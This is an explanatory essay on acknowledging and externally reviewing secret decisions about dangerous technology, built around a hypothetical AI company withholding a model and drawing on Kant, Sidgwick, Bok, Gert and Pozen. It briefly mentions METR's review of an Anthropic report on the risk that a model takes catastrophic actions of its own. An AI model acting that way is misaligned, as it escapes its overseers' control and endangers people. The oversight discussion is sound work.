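# Publicity and outside review of secret decisions about dangerous technology

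## What it means to acknowledge and review a secret decision

Governments and companies sometimes decide in secret whether to build, release, withhold or pause a dangerous technology. A secret decision is one whose content, reasons or existence the decision-maker deliberately keeps from the people affected. Defenders of such secrecy usually argue that an open explanation would help an attacker or a rival, while critics usually object that outsiders then cannot tell a sound decision from a careless or self-serving one. Public acknowledgement partly addresses this objection. It is an open statement that someone has made a decision or is keeping a secret, even if the details stay hidden. Outside review goes further by having people who do not belong to the deciding body examine the decision together with its confidential evidence.

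Suppose an AI company finds in testing that its new model can break into the control systems of hospitals and power stations, and decides not to release it. If the company explains exactly why, including the kind of flaw the model exploits, it shows attackers what to look for, and some of them may find the flaw with weaker tools. If it explains nothing, customers, regulators and the public have to take its judgment on trust, if they learn of the decision at all.

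### Five layers of disclosure

The company can disclose or hide at least five things, and it can mostly decide on each one separately.

| Layer | In the example |
|---|---|
| Existence of the decision | "We have trained a model that we will not release." |
| Rule | "We withhold any model that lets an unskilled person attack critical infrastructure." |
| Reasons | "This model does so, and we have no safeguard that reliably stops it." |
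| Evidence | Test scores, records of the model's behaviour, experts' written judgments |
| Technical content | The flaws that the model found, the instructions that led it to them, the model itself |

A company can publish a rule years before any model meets its conditions, then stay silent when one does. It can also announce a decision without publishing the rule behind it. Second-order publicity means being open about the rules for keeping secrets but not about the secrets themselves. Legal scholars treat hidden rules as a problem in their own right. The article *Secret Law* (2018) weighs the threat that unpublished law poses to democratic accountability and individual liberty against the national security purposes it serves, and offers criteria for telling the worst instances from the harmless ones.

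Evaluators can also disclose evidence without disclosing all the technical content. In a piece summarised by its British counterpart, UK AISI, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and method but withhold the hazardous parts, such as questions about biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

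The reason for a secret decision cannot always be separated from the secret itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes freedom-of-information requests in which an authority cannot give its exact reason for refusing a document without revealing what the document contains. Sometimes the authority will not confirm or deny that the document exists, which American lawyers call a Glomar response. The AI company could face the same difficulty. If it says that it withheld the model because of what the model did to one manufacturer's infusion pumps, it also tells attackers which pumps to examine.

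*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), which builds on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, provides terms for the first layer, existence. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is keeping something from them, and deep when they do not know even that. An employee can ask what happened at a closed meeting about their performance only if they know the meeting took place. In August 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, turned a deep secret into a shallow one when it disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to ship, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

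Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. The sorts of people can matter more than the number. Pozen imagines a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, were also told, the plot might well not go ahead. By the same measure, an AI company makes its secret shallower when it tells its board and a government agency about a withheld model, even if it tells the public nothing.

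Pozen also admits that the measure has a problem, because a secret's depth depends on how one describes it. The public knows that AI companies have unreleased models, so under that description no withheld model is a deep secret. But the fact that a particular model can disable a power station may still be a very deep secret.

Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, finds three meanings of "publicity" in political theory: citizens' access to information, the shared setting in which they discuss it, and a hypothetical test that comes from Immanuel Kant. An act passes this test if one could openly state the principle behind it without defeating the act or losing its justification.

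### The grounds for secrecy

The AI company's main ground for secrecy is an information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. This is a security ground, and developers already act on it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because those details could themselves aid misuse.

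Fear of helping a rival is harder to classify as a reason for secrecy. It is a security concern when the rival is a hostile state and a commercial one when the rival is another firm, and a single training method may interest both. The security concern rests on an older doctrine called reason of state. As Pitseys explains it, a government must keep strategic information from its citizens to keep it from its enemies, because anything it tells the first group also reaches the second.

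Protecting sources is a security reason for secrecy when exposure would deprive an intelligence service of an agent or a method of interception. It can also mean keeping an ordinary promise of confidence, such as one made to a customer who reported a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the need to gather information from third parties among the grounds on which authorities refuse access to documents, along with privacy, trade secrets, defence, international negotiations and competing bids for public contracts.

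One argument for secrecy, unrelated to attackers, is that it allows candid discussion. On this view, people reason better behind closed doors because an audience tempts them to play to the crowd or to conform. Pitseys, who worked as a political adviser during the Belgian constitutional negotiations of 2010–2011, accepts that publicity can do this damage, but replies that closed-door discussions can have the same faults and that the negotiating parties should not be the ones to judge whether secrecy improves their own discussion.

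Commercial advantage is not a security ground either, although one document can contain redactions made for both reasons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would take actions of its own that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic had removed five passages before publishing the assessment, labelling four of the redactions "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety label would have been more accurate if it had also mentioned operational security. METR could draw these distinctions because it had read the missing passages, while the public could see only the labels.

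The grounds for secrecy can also lapse. Authorities release some documents later, or only to some people. Bids for a public contract usually stop being sensitive once the authority has awarded it. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, but a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

### Who reviews, and when

Insiders usually review a secret decision first. A company's safety team or internal auditors can see nearly everything, and they can raise an objection while the decision is still open. But they work for the people whose decision they are judging. Brundage and colleagues note that a company's statements draw on deep access but lack the credibility of a source without conflicts of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but see too little to assess the risk.

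Governments and companies try to get round this by giving selected outsiders access to secret information. A government gives scientists or judges a security clearance, and a company signs a contract with a reviewer who promises confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply missing expertise. The amount of access varies a good deal. For an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR thinks investigating an AI system's misbehaviour takes more access than this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

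Public review involves the most people and the widest range of interests, including those of the people who bear the risk, but the public can review only the published layers of a decision. To do more than take a reviewer's word, the public needs evidence transparency, which means publishing enough of the evidence behind a review for readers to judge the conclusion themselves.

Timing affects what a review can accomplish. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then addressed. METR conducts reviews both before and after release. In September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August.

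A review after release cannot undo the release, but it can change how the company justifies it. When METR finished reviewing the Claude Opus 4.6 assessment in March 2026, the model had been in public use for weeks. Anthropic still revised its document after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two objections that it had rated significant and six that it had rated minor. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, which had passed with no major incident. A reviewer who reports before release lacks this evidence, and reporting early gives the reviewer no power unless the decision-maker has to listen or chooses to.

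The body under review may have editorial control, which is the power to change, approve or block what the reviewer publishes. In the Claude Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication altogether. METR reworded only one minor point, and it hopes to limit such control to redactions in future. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company's board receive the full report and the public receive a summary, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair.

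A redaction statement, in which a reviewer publicly states whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, serves a similar purpose. METR judges a company's redactions by their scope, whether the stated justification holds, how they balance the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in openness, and whether the missing text bears on any substantive disagreement between METR and the company.

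### What "disinterested" requires

A disinterested reviewer gains or loses nothing by the verdict, in money, career, access or reputation. Belonging to another organisation is therefore not enough.

Financial ties are the easiest of these to check. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would keep the fee independent of the findings. They would also stop auditors from relying heavily on one client. Other industries typically cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees, but a specialist AI auditor might find it hard to stay below that because there are so few leading AI companies. They also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies.

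The need for continued access puts a subtler pressure on reviewers. Even a reviewer with a fixed fee may suspect that it will not be invited back after a harsh report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies and that this affected its judgment calls, including which redactions it contested. METR still stood by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, though each could withhold its own non-public information.

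A scientist who has spent years warning about a technology, or mocking such warnings, has a reputation to lose if the evidence points the other way. A reputation for accuracy, however, does not depend on which side the verdict favours.

Experts on a dangerous technology are often not independent, because people tend to learn the technology by working on it. The best judges of a weapon design have usually worked in a weapons laboratory, and many of the people who understand the most advanced AI models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all such people could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose holding the lead auditor to the strictest standard and having everyone else on the team disclose their shareholdings. A recent employee of an AI company might then work on a narrow technical question without leading the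 audit. This keeps such experts on the review team, but it means the team is not wholly disinterested.

### Questions to ask of each case

The same questions apply to secret decisions about bombs, codes, viruses and AI models, although these decisions differ in almost every way, including who had the right to make them.

1. What did the decision-maker acknowledge, and when? An announcement made before the decision takes effect leaves people time to object. One made thirty years later mostly serves historians.
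2. Who reviewed the decision, and what did they stand to gain or lose by the verdict?
3. What did the reviewers see? They may have had the raw evidence and the technical content, or only a summary that the decision-maker prepared.
4. Who controlled what the reviewers published, and did the reviewers tell readers about any redactions that mattered?
5. Could the review change the decision? Some reviewers can block it. Others can only advise, or arrive when the thing is already done and hope to influence the next one.

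## Must the principle behind a secret decision be fit to state in public?

An AI company that withholds a dangerous model may have good reason to hide what the model can do, but it is harder to see why it should need to hide the principle behind its decision. Immanuel Kant took the need to hide a principle as a sign of injustice. In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I break my promises when keeping them becomes expensive".

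A maxim fails Kant's test if publishing it would defeat its purpose or turn everyone against the plan. Kant holds that such general opposition can only arise because the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

### What Kant's test covers

Kant applies the test to the maxim and not to the act, so it allows a lot of secrecy. The company may hide the model, the flaws it found and the date of the decision, as long as it could state its principle openly. Private motives do not count either, so the company's maxim may still pass even if one manager voted to withhold the model only to spite a colleague.

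As Kant himself acknowledges, passing the publicity test does not show that a maxim is just, because someone with decisively superior power has no need to conceal anything. A company with no serious rival and no regulator, for example, could announce that it releases whatever is most profitable and lose nothing by doing so.

Kant has an ideal, rational public in mind. Real people may be frightened or badly informed, so neither their outcry nor their indifference settles whether a maxim is just. This standard protects unpopular but defensible decisions, but it also lets a decision-maker run the test alone and dismiss any actual objector as irrational. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity when there is a real chance the policies will become public.

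Kant's examples are less persuasive than his principle. He argues that a people may not rebel against a tyrant, even though the tyrant suffers no injustice by losing power. If the people had openly reserved the right to use force against their ruler when they founded the state, they would have claimed authority over him. He would not really have been the ruler, and the state they wanted would never have come into being. So the maxim of rebellion defeats itself when published. But the ruler can safely announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, because nobody can resist him.

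This result depends on who is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a more powerful despot can publish more maxims without harming the plan. The example does not show that a rational public would approve of the executions.

Kant's verdict in his annexation example, that the annexation is unjust, is more appealing, but his reason for it is just as weak. A large state wants to absorb a small one that cuts its territory in two. Kant argues that it cannot announce this because the small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the small state. But if the neighbours are too weak or too indifferent to intervene, the large state can publish its maxim and still go ahead. Kant can correctly reply that passing the test never proved anything just, but this means the test is least useful against those with the most power to do harm.

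Kant also sketched a positive version of the test, which he left to develop on another occasion. It holds that maxims that *need* publicity to achieve their end are in harmony with right. An AI company's offer to pause if its rivals pause is a good candidate, since it cannot work unless the rivals hear of it. But a tyrant's threat to execute rebels also needs publicity to deter them, so a maxim can meet this condition and still be unjust.

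The test can also reject a just action. Suppose the police plan to raid a mafia's premises next Tuesday. Announcing the plan would defeat it, because the mafiosi would stay away, but hardly anyone would conclude that the raid is unjust.

### The problem of generality

The raid fails the publicity test only because its maxim includes the date. The police could openly say "we raid criminal gangs without warning" and still surprise the mafia on Tuesday. Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) raises the general problem that the more detail a maxim contains, the more likely it is that publishing it will defeat its purpose. Almost any maxim can pass if enough detail is removed.

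Here is the AI company's decision to withhold its model, stated at three levels of detail.

| Maxim | If the company published it |
|---|---|
| "We withhold this model because it can take over one manufacturer's infusion pumps through the way they install updates." | Attackers would know which pumps to examine and where to look. Publication defeats the purpose. |
| "We withhold any model that lets an unskilled person attack critical infrastructure, until we have a safeguard that reliably stops it." | Attackers would learn little of use. Outsiders could object to the rule, or catch the company breaking it. |
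| "We keep things secret when openness would do more harm than good." | Nobody could use it against the company, and nobody could name a decision that it rules out. |

Kant never says how much detail a maxim should contain, yet the level of detail determines whether it passes his publicity test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from Luban, of how easily one can exploit this. Courts aim at peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept verdicts more readily. Publishing a maxim that describes this arrangement may well defeat its purpose. But the courts could state the maxim more generally: if the best way to pursue one legitimate goal is to let people think one is pursuing another, let them think so. Publishing that version would not expose the deception, so the courts could continue it.

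The middle version in the table seems the right one to test. It includes the facts the company uses to justify its decision and leaves out those that would only help someone find the flaw. This rule of thumb fails when the justification is itself the secret, as with the Glomar response, in which an authority will neither confirm nor deny that a document exists. According to the encyclopedia, even this practice can pass under a more general maxim, so long as the public can debate the permitted grounds for it and procedural checks are in place. This is a real concession, because Kant wanted the maxim to be enough on its own, and here it also needs the checks.

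### When self-defeat is a sign of injustice

Kant does not explain why a maxim is unjust if making it public would defeat its purpose. He calls the principle "indemonstrably certain", like an axiom. Luban's explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound, is that self-defeat counts against a maxim only if whatever frustrates the plan rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds.

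This resolves the raid example, because the mafiosi who would hide on Tuesday have no justified claim to escape arrest, so their hiding is not evidence against the police. It also explains why another of Kant's examples works so well. If a state announced that it would drop any treaty once its survival was at stake, it would find no allies. Other states would have good reason to refuse, since they are entitled to promises they can rely on.

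Applied to the AI company, Luban's answer distinguishes how attackers would respond to an announcement from how customers and regulators would. If publishing the maxim would defeat the company's plan only because attackers would exploit the pumps, that does not count against the company. But if the company has withheld the model to use it privately against its own customers, publication would defeat the plan because customers would leave and regulators would step in, and both would be right to do so. The company could still cite attackers as a reason for secrecy, since they too would learn something. One test is whether the plan would still fail if everyone except the attackers knew about it. If so, security was not the whole reason for secrecy.

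To apply Luban's answer, one must already know whose opposition is justified. Kant wanted a criterion that anyone could apply easily, without first settling such questions. Luban's version is not such a criterion, but it does direct attention to the people whose objections the decision-maker would most like to avoid.

### Sidgwick's defence of secret morality

Luban observes that Kant's ideal assumes ordinary citizens can think through political questions without a guardian, and that it rejects a tradition, going back to Plato, in which governments rely on noble lies. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, was less confident about ordinary citizens. He was a utilitarian, who judged acts by their effect on total happiness, and on that view secrecy should be judged the same way.

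Sidgwick starts from acts that do good only while they are rare. For example, a bridge that a single traveller can cross safely may break under an army. Universal celibacy would be a catastrophe, yet society can openly let anyone stay celibate, because the permission does not weaken the desires that lead most people to marry. But people refrain from lying largely because they think it wrong, and that sentiment would decay once everyone recognised lying as legitimate. So a utilitarian who is sure that a particular lie would do good has a reason to tell it and keep quiet about the principle that permits it.

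Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do, and privately recommend, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. It may also be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. If perfect secrecy is likely, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend in private. Since this conclusion would do damage if it spread, he adds that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". He therefore rejects even second-order publicity, which is openness about the rules for keeping secrets.

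He hedged the argument more than his reputation suggests. He thought a conscientious person could be sure that such an exception would do no harm overall only in "very rare" circumstances, and he warned that concealment damages the habit of truthfulness. He also considered professions that quietly relax a moral rule for their own members, and concluded that most such relaxations serve the convenience of individuals more than the interest of the community.

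Sidgwick's argument is about hiding a rule, not a dangerous fact. A company that conceals the pump flaw needs no secret morality, because it could state its rule to anyone. It would need Sidgwick's argument if its real rule were "we keep our published safety commitments unless a rival is about to overtake us". That rule works only while other companies keep their commitments and nobody knows that this one does not. A utilitarian could excuse the rule if its results were good enough. But the company would be judging the results of a rule that suits it, which is the situation Sidgwick distrusted in the professions.

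### The "Government House" objection

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), but they illustrate the objection with a scene in which white administrators sit in cane chairs and discuss how best to govern the natives. The administrators can consult one another and the imperial government, but not the people they govern, and they tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is the best thing to do.

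This is hard to rebut as a claim about how people make bad decisions. Decision-makers who shut out the people affected don't hear the criticism that would expose a bad policy, and they may never notice what they missed. A closed group of engineers and executives has the same problem, whatever moral theory its members hold.

Williams also made a purely logical argument, which is much weaker. If utilitarianism is true, and some plausible factual assumptions hold, it is better that people not believe it. If it is false, it is certainly better that they not believe it. So it is better either way. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, shows that this argument uses "better" in two senses. In the first case it means that people would be happier, and in the second that they would avoid a false belief.

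### A modern defence and the replies to it

De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must accept some secret morality. They give an example for each part of Sidgwick's claim. Publicly asking people to donate 10 percent of their income may raise more for the poor than demanding everything they can spare, but someone able to meet the harder standard should hear about it privately. In the other examples, a counter-terrorism officer teaches a chosen few how to break prisoners psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. A general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children, because the army would fight worse if soldiers knew that fathers could desert unpunished. A surgeon secretly kills one patient to save four others with the organs, and is not caught.

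De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon acts rightly if secrecy is perfect and there is no temptation to repeat the act when it is riskier. They add that real surgeons can never be certain of this, so even private advice should probably rule the killing out. This makes the defence much weaker in practice. Governments and companies cannot count on perfect secrecy either, so they have to include the damage from exposure when they weigh the consequences of a secret decision.

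Several philosophers hold that morality is public by nature, so a secret morality is not a morality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer correctly reply that a definition cannot settle whether an act that is right only in secret is ever justified. But they direct this reply partly at John Rawls, and Eggleston points out that Rawls expressly declined to argue from definitions. Rawls thought publicity was a reasonable condition to impose, and asked readers to judge it by the theory of justice it belongs to. A consequentialist can still answer that the condition does not seem reasonable.

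Their exchange with Brad Hooker is more directly relevant to dangerous technology. Hooker thinks people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, with an exception for preventing disaster, and he condemns secret morality as paternalistic. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine an army that can hold off an invader only because its soldiers, who judge danger badly, never retreat without orders. One far cleverer soldier sees that resistance is futile, escapes, and meets a television crew. If he explains that he broke the rule to avoid disaster, other soldiers will start seeing disasters everywhere and the defence will collapse, so he has to make up a story. Hooker's exception can therefore require the deception he condemns. Governments usually give the same reason, preventing disaster, for keeping weapons research secret.

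Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), replies that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for guiding how people react to one another, and so for justifying one's conduct to others. He also points out that, on the rival view, an act can be right even though it is also right for other people to blame and punish whoever did it. This shows that the view is odd, but does not refute it. Sidgwick had already accepted something similar about rebellion. He thought it was sometimes necessary but should always be resisted and punished, since people would otherwise rebel without good cause.

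Another reply is that endorsing secrecy undermines trust. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, recalls a debate in which Singer urged people to give about 10 percent of their income, far less than he had once thought obligatory. Caplan calls it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good. That is too strong, since Singer may have changed his mind or chosen a different emphasis, but his defence of secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. A company that endorsed secret rules would give readers the same reason to doubt all its published safety policies.

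Eggleston sides with Sidgwick and rejects even the weakest publicity condition, which rules out a theory only if it could require everyone to stop believing it. He thinks this condition is unfair to consequentialists because it exempts the promotion of a moral theory from judgment by results. He also thinks it is too demanding. Someone might be able to prevent a disaster only by an act that would make everyone abandon common-sense morality. Common-sense morality requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice, so it would require the act and fail the condition. Eggleston argues that nearly every moral theory, including Kant's, fails the condition in some such case, though he admits that these cases are unlikely to arise.

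These arguments show that a moral theory can be true without meeting the publicity condition. They show much less about institutions, which need good rules whichever theory is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves list five reasons for openness in most circumstances: a shared code supports trust, open discussion exposes mistakes, elites easily convince themselves that they deserve their privileges, teachers can pass on only a morality they can state, and most people would rather not be deceived by those in authority. They even conclude that society should publicly condemn secret morality, and that readers are right to feel uneasy about their paper.

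### Reasons that can face the people at risk

In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok argues that a would-be liar must be able to justify the lie to reasonable people of all allegiances, including those it would deceive or put at risk. The liar's own conscience is not a sufficient test because it is too easy to satisfy, and neither is the approval of friends and colleagues, who often share the liar's training, loyalties and interests. One of her examples is the 1964 American presidential election, in which Lyndon Johnson ran as the candidate of peace while his administration was preparing to escalate the war in Vietnam. Advisers could agree among themselves that this was for the best, but voters had no chance to answer them.

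Bok is less severe about secrecy than about lying. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies* (2018), quotes her view in *Secrets* (1983) that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not". Mahon argues that keeping a secret also needs a justification, though a weaker one. Their views differ little on governments and large companies, because Bok is far more suspicious of secrecy when it accompanies power over others. Both would say that a company that declines to discuss its unreleased models is keeping a secret, while one that falsely says it has none is lying.

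Suppose the AI company's safety team, lawyers and directors all agree to say nothing about the pumps. By Bok's standard, they have consulted only colleagues. Patients and hospital managers might well accept that the public should not hear the details, but insist that hospitals get a private warning so that staff can disconnect the pumps. The insiders might not have thought of this, or might have rejected it because it would upset the manufacturer.

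Bok improves on Kant by including the people at risk among the judges. But a decision-maker still often cannot consult them without revealing the secret, and may then assume, because it is convenient, that they would agree. For deception by governments, Bok proposes debating the kind of practice openly in advance. For example, a city can approve the use of unmarked police cars without learning which cars they are.

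Bernard Gert, in *Morality* (1998), reached a similar position by a different argument. He held that one may break a moral rule, such as the rule against deceiving people, only if an impartial and rational person could favour *publicly allowing* violations of that kind. One first describes the violation using only morally relevant facts, such as the harm it would cause, the harm it would prevent and the available alternatives. One then compares what would happen if everyone knew such violations were allowed with what would happen if everyone knew they were not. The surgeon's killing fails this test even if nobody ever discovers it, because patients who knew that surgeons were allowed to do this would stay away from hospitals.

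Gert's method partly solves the problem of generality. The description of the decision can leave out the make of the pump, which is morally irrelevant, but must include the danger to patients. The company therefore cannot justify its secrecy by saying only that "we keep things secret when openness would do more harm than good". The complaint about arguing from definitions applies to Gert's account of what morality is, but it does not show that his method serves institutions badly. Unlike the imaginary surgeon, a government or company will act on the same rule many times and will probably not hide it for ever.

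Bok and Gert would have the company test its decision in different ways. Suppose it has promised to announce every dangerous model within a month, and now wants to break the promise because of the pumps. Under Gert's method, it must consider what would happen if everyone knew that companies may break such promises whenever they believe that disclosure would help attackers. The promises would be worth little, because companies would often believe this. If a regulator had to agree to the delay, and it had to end once the manufacturer had fixed the pumps, many rational people could favour allowing it, though others might not. But the company can do all of this without consulting anyone, and its forecast will probably favour itself. Bok would have it seek out people who depend on the pumps, or someone who can speak for them and keep the secret.

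## Can the public rely on a review it cannot see?

Suppose the AI company in the infusion-pump example takes Bok's advice. It finds a doctor who can speak for patients, shows the doctor its evidence in confidence, and announces that the doctor agrees with its decision to withhold the model. The patients still have not seen the evidence, so instead of trusting the company, they now have to trust a doctor whom the company chose and who knows only what the company disclosed.

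Political theorists have mostly discussed this problem as it applies to governments. *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), by the political scientist Dennis Thompson, describes a conflict within democracy. Voters need information to hold officials to account, but some policies that voters want, such as catching spies, fail if officials describe them in public. Officials cannot ask voters to consent to a particular secret without revealing it. Pozen reports that Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", a term borrowed from physics.

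### Approving the rules in advance

Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a solution in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). On their view, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must be able to debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. Sagar illustrates the rule with secret prisons in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). A government that wanted them would need citizens to approve the general policy, but would not have to discuss any particular prison.

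This is second-order publicity, and it is stricter for officials than Kant's test because real citizens have to give their approval. Pozen thinks secrecy on these terms can count as a victory for democracy. If voters authorise certain officials to keep certain kinds of secret, officials who do so faithfully and submit to review later are carrying out the voters' wishes.

But approving a rule does not settle whether a given case falls under it. Thompson acknowledged this, writing that there can be "no substitute for the consideration of particulars". Citizens might approve a rule that lets companies withhold models able to attack critical infrastructure and still not know whether a particular model is one of them, so someone has to examine the model.

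People can demand to see a secret only if it is shallow, meaning that they know it exists. Pozen points out that the institutions meant to open up government depend on this too. A request under the American Freedom of Information Act has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit has to start from a known grievance. Neither is much use against a secret that nobody suspects, and officials may even make their secrets deeper to avoid such requests and lawsuits.

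Pozen therefore prefers rules that make officials disclose things without being asked. Congress could require the executive branch to publish the types of secret activity it undertakes, its reasons and the legal authority it relies on, and could ask for the specifics in confidence. It could also require the executive branch to disclose its legal interpretations, since what a president believes the law allows is a good guide to what the president will do. Sweden goes further and has its agencies list their documents in an official register, so outsiders can at least see which documents exist, even if they cannot read them.

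Under George W. Bush, the CIA had been holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons for perhaps four years before the *Washington Post* revealed it in 2005. A 2002 legal opinion, which concluded that the federal law against torture did not restrain the president in wartime, stayed secret for nearly two years until someone leaked it. A second-order rule would have forced the government to disclose the opinion and the prisons' existence, but not their locations.

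Officials can also break a disclosure rule without outsiders ever finding out. Pozen replies that the rule at least makes such officials lawbreakers, which discourages concealment. He accepts that the public sometimes cannot be told anything in advance, but says the executive should then tell Congress, or failing that other agencies, or failing that more people within the same agency. He objects least to a deep secret when its keepers have clear authority, face a crisis and have narrow aims, when disclosure would be very harmful, and when they reveal it afterwards as fully and quickly as they can.

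The legal scholar Condon points out that shallow secrets, which the public knows exist, can also conceal illegal conduct. Citizens who know that a file exists may still be unable to read it.

### Giving reasons that outsiders will not read

Officials often write down their reasons for a secret decision even when no court or voter is likely to see them. Lawyers usually value reasons because outsiders can test them. Deeks argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that secret reasons still provide some of the same benefits, mainly by improving the decision.

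An official who has to give reasons must first collect and compare them, which takes time, brings in more information and draws attention to legal limits. In a large bureaucracy, the memo setting out those reasons then has to get past other people. If an American secretary of state wants to move aid away from Pakistan, specialists in South Asia, migration, human rights and military affairs can all criticize the draft. A CIA memo from 1967 recorded that the officials who approved covert operations had questioned the agency's proposals, amended them and occasionally refused them outright.

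Deeks identifies several audiences for such reasons: the officials who must carry out the decision, other agencies, foreign allies, and future administrations that will inherit the files. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States gave its NATO allies classified reasons for blaming al-Qaeda, to persuade them to invoke the alliance's promise of collective defence. Most of these audiences cannot overrule the decision, but they can refuse to help, delay, or think less of the person who wrote the reasons.

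The last audience is an imaginary public. A former CIA lawyer described applying "the Washington Post test", which meant considering how Americans would react if they read about an operation in the newspaper. American rules provide for declassifying most records after 25 years, so an official may think about historians too. Deeks calls the effect on reputation "weak but real", which seems about right.

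Deeks also argues that reasons matter more for secret decisions than for public ones, because the public is less likely to get a chance to object later. This is a good argument for requiring the memo, but it gives the public little reason to trust what the memo contains. The memo's usefulness also depends heavily on who reads it. An AI company whose executives all own shares in it and write their reasons only for one another will benefit less than a government department that sends its draft to a rival department.

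### When openness makes things worse

Governments often argue that secrecy allows candid discussion. When the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, the attorney general argued that ministers must have the confidence to challenge one another in private. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) quotes the attorney general's worry that disclosure could damage this "thinking space where it is most needed".

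Jon Elster, a political theorist, compared the American constitutional convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, with the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which debated in public. He found more serious argument and less grandstanding in the American convention. But he also described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy," by which speakers with an audience have to present selfish demands as serving the public interest, and may have to moderate them to be believed. Simone Chambers, in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), likewise warns that speakers in private can appeal to narrow interests they would be ashamed to defend in the open.

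Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) makes the fullest case for secret deliberation in legislatures. In an essay on the book for the Independent Institute, the philosopher Jimmy Licon explains that legislators who deliberate in private can change their minds without looking unprincipled, offer concessions, and test half-formed proposals on opponents who will find the flaws. But Kogelmann defends secrecy only if outside mechanisms hold the participants accountable and the body chooses its members in a particular way.

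These arguments support hiding the discussion, but not its result or the fact that it took place. The delegates in Philadelphia published the constitution they had written, and the states could still reject it. Outsiders usually get no such chance to see and reject a secret decision about a weapon, so the secrecy that encourages candour lacks the check that made it safe in Philadelphia.

Licon cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that experts rely on trained intuitions they cannot fully put into words. If experts may act only on reasons the public can follow, they must either invent such reasons or ignore part of what they know. A virologist who senses that an experiment is unsafe may be right without being able to prove it to a layperson. Another virologist might understand, though, so Nguyen's point supports expert review more than no review.

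Openness can also do direct physical harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts information hazards into types, and the type affects which layer of a decision must stay secret. *Types of information hazards* lists the following definitions from his paper:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Redaction can often deal with it, since the rest of the document remains readable.
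- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed instructions. A reviewer who publishes the reasons for a decision may give the idea away.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts or ideas that may already be "known". Here even public acknowledgement can do damage, because it shows attackers where to look.

An attention hazard is the best excuse for a deep secret. It is also a convenient one, because outsiders cannot assess the hazard without learning the secret.

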